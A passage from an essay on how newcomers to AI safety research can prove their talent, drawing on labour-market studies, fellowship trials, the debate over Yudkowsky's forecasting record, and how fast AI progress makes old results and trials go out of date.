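Many newcomers can't arrange such a trial alone, and an employer may have little reason to offer one even if the field would benefit. Terviö (2009), in *Superstars and Mediocrities*, explains why. Suppose a laboratory can hire either an established researcher who produces 100 units of value a year or a newcomer who has a 10% chance of producing 300 a year and otherwise produces 50. The newcomer produces 75 on average in the first year, so the laboratory gives up 25 units by trying her. If she is a star and works for ten more years, she will produce 2,000 more than the established researcher would. Since the chance of this is 10%, the expected gain is 200.

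The laboratory won't receive most of that gain, because other employers will bid up her salary once they can see that she is a star. She could pay for her own trial by working for very little at first, but few people can afford to do that. She could also promise to stay for a modest salary, but nobody could hold her to it. Employers therefore compete too hard for people with known records and try out too few new people, and mediocre people keep jobs that somebody untested would probably do better.

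*The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* looked for this pattern in four decades of performance records from one such market. More than a fifth of experienced hires had already shown less ability than the average recent novice.

In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2013) tested what happens when somebody does pay for the trial. She invited data-entry workers on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelancers, to apply for a ten-hour job, and 3,767 people applied at $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random, then rated them publicly on the site's five-point scale.

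In the next two months, 12% of the inexperienced workers she hadn't picked found any work on the site. Among those she had picked and given an ordinary, uninformative comment, 30% did. They earned $27 on average, compared with $10 for the others. Experienced workers gained nothing from another ordinary review. Across both groups, hiring a worker cost her about $17 and raised that worker's later earnings by about $20 within two months and $66 within six.

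Workers seem to have benefited more from the rating than from the practice. Their prospects didn't improve when other employers could see only that Pallais had hired them, but improved as soon as her evaluations appeared. For some workers with good ratings, she added details of their speed, accuracy and punctuality. Revealing that a worker had met the deadline raised later earnings by $24 on average, while revealing a missed deadline lowered them by $35. An honest trial therefore helps employers choose but will hurt some of the people who take it.

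Alignment research is far harder to grade than data entry, so a short trial would reveal less in AI safety. But unlike Terviö's laboratory, a funder who cares about the whole field still benefits if a star it discovered moves to another safety organisation, and loses that benefit only if she leaves for work that doesn't help the field. Fellowships such as MATS already pay for trials on this basis. Their mentors could make the trials more informative by describing what each fellow did, how long it took and what went wrong, as the detailed reviews on oDesk did.

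The fellowships' value as trials is much less certain. A fellow who finds a safety job afterwards has convinced an employer, which is roughly what Pallais measured, but might have done so without the fellowship. Pallais could rule that out because she chose whom to hire at random. Employers' decisions also don't show that a fellow's research is good, and the grades reviewers gave MATS fellows' research plans hardly predicted their later publications.

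### Work whose value shows late or stays disputed

A trial needs a result that judges can recognise within a few years. Other people ignored several of Wei Dai's best ideas for much longer than that, so he would have had to give up under any reasonable stopping rule based on recognition. One alignment researcher suggests paying newcomers to investigate the hardest questions from scratch for one to four years, and admits that this is expensive. At $80,000 a year each, paying 100 people for two years would cost $16 million, nearly half of what the Long-Term Future Fund has ever given away.

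Even a long public record may not settle a claim of talent, as people found when they argued about Yudkowsky's in 2022. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. By 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky had guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently thought his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans by 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

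Garfinkel considered these two predictions clearly wrong and thought others had only become less plausible with time. For example, in a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers in a basement finding the key insights and writing an AI that could then improve itself, without needing much computing power. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

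Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked, and his critics thought this made them nearly worthless. One replied that Yudkowsky was very young when he made the two clear errors and had long since disowned them, that the 2001 forecast was presented as only a guess, and that many researchers still agreed with him on the rest. The critic was sure that a similar search would turn up embarrassing examples for any other leading figure. Garfinkel answered that few people of that age start an organisation because they expect a technology to kill everyone within about a decade, so the early errors reveal a tendency. He later conceded that he should have explained how he chose the examples, and that the examples didn't fully support his conclusion about deference.

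Another critic argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, since only people who make bold claims can make bold errors. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but denied that this made his probabilities unusually reliable. Separating the talent for finding important questions from the talent for forecasting resolves much of the dispute, since a person can be among the most capable at one and ordinary at the other. Yudkowsky identified a problem long before most people took it seriously, which is good evidence of the first talent but much weaker evidence of the second. His errors count mainly against his talent for forecasting.

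Which of the two talents matters depends on the decision. A funder looking for new research directions can back an original thinker whose probabilities are too extreme, but a donor choosing between AI safety and preventing pandemics needs accurate probabilities. If the chance that AI kills everyone anyway is 95% instead of 50%, work to prevent extinction from other causes is worth a tenth as much.

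Forecasts with dates are easier to judge. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records a public disagreement in 2022 between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%. Models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Since Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability, the result doubles the odds that he understood the question better than Christiano did. Someone who had thought them equally likely to be right should now put about 67% on Yudkowsky.

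If no AI had won gold, the evidence for Christiano would have been much weaker, because 92% is only slightly more than 84%. About eight such failures would be needed to cancel one success. A single bet on an unlikely event can therefore be informative, but only if the event happens. Even then, it gives no direct evidence about who would do better alignment research.

Someone whose work may not be proven valuable for decades can still make it easier to judge. She can list all her main claims now, so that nobody later remembers only the hits or only the misses, and attach dates and probabilities where possible. She can also ask different people to judge whether the question is important, whether her argument is valid and whether her forecasts came true. A critic who thinks her question is unimportant may still agree that her argument is valid. If even sympathetic judges can't find a valid new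 point after several years, she has little reason to keep counting on eventual recognition.

### How AI progress makes old results expire

An olympiad gold medal was rare evidence of human talent in 2022, and neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano thought AI was likely to match it within three years. *hurtling through 2026* notes that the models that reached gold level in 2025 still failed the sixth problem. DeepTech reported that by late 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge had used Claude to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. An employer therefore now has less reason to care about an old olympiad score.

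Results from trial work also go out of date. A coding project from 2023 may mostly show how quickly someone wrote routine code, which AI agents now write. A project from this year partly shows how good the person's AI model was, so a later applicant with a better model can look more capable even if she isn't. People who record their trials should note which tools they used and occasionally repeat an old task with current ones.

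If the abilities that matter keep changing, old scores also become less informative. Suppose a person's ability at this year's work has a correlation of 0.8 with her ability at last year's. A single score of +2.5 from three years ago then supports an estimate of only about +0.4 today, half of what a new score would support. At one project a year, she can never know her current ability more precisely than she would after about two projects if the work did not change. At three projects a year, that limit rises to about three and a half projects. Short trials are therefore better than long ones when the work changes quickly, as long as judges can still tell good short projects from bad ones.

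Fast AI progress also means that time spent on testing takes away more of a person's expected contribution. In a reply to the 2022 forum post, a commenter modelled a career in which AI has a 5% chance each year of making all later work irrelevant and the person's productivity grows by 30% a year up to a ceiling. A year's delay then reduces her lifetime contribution by about 7%, so a year of exploration is worth it if she finds a path that is at least 7% better. Jack Clark estimates a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. If human safety research stopped mattering at that point, the chance of later work becoming irrelevant would be about 37% a year over the next two years. Someone whose productivity stayed constant would then lose more than a third of her expected contribution by spending a year only on testing herself.

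Human work may well matter for longer than that. But the shorter the time left, the stronger the reason to choose trial projects that somebody needs anyway, such as reproducing a doubtful result or looking for flaws in a company's safety argument. She learns something about her ability even if such a project goes badly, and the field benefits from the trial itself if it goes well.
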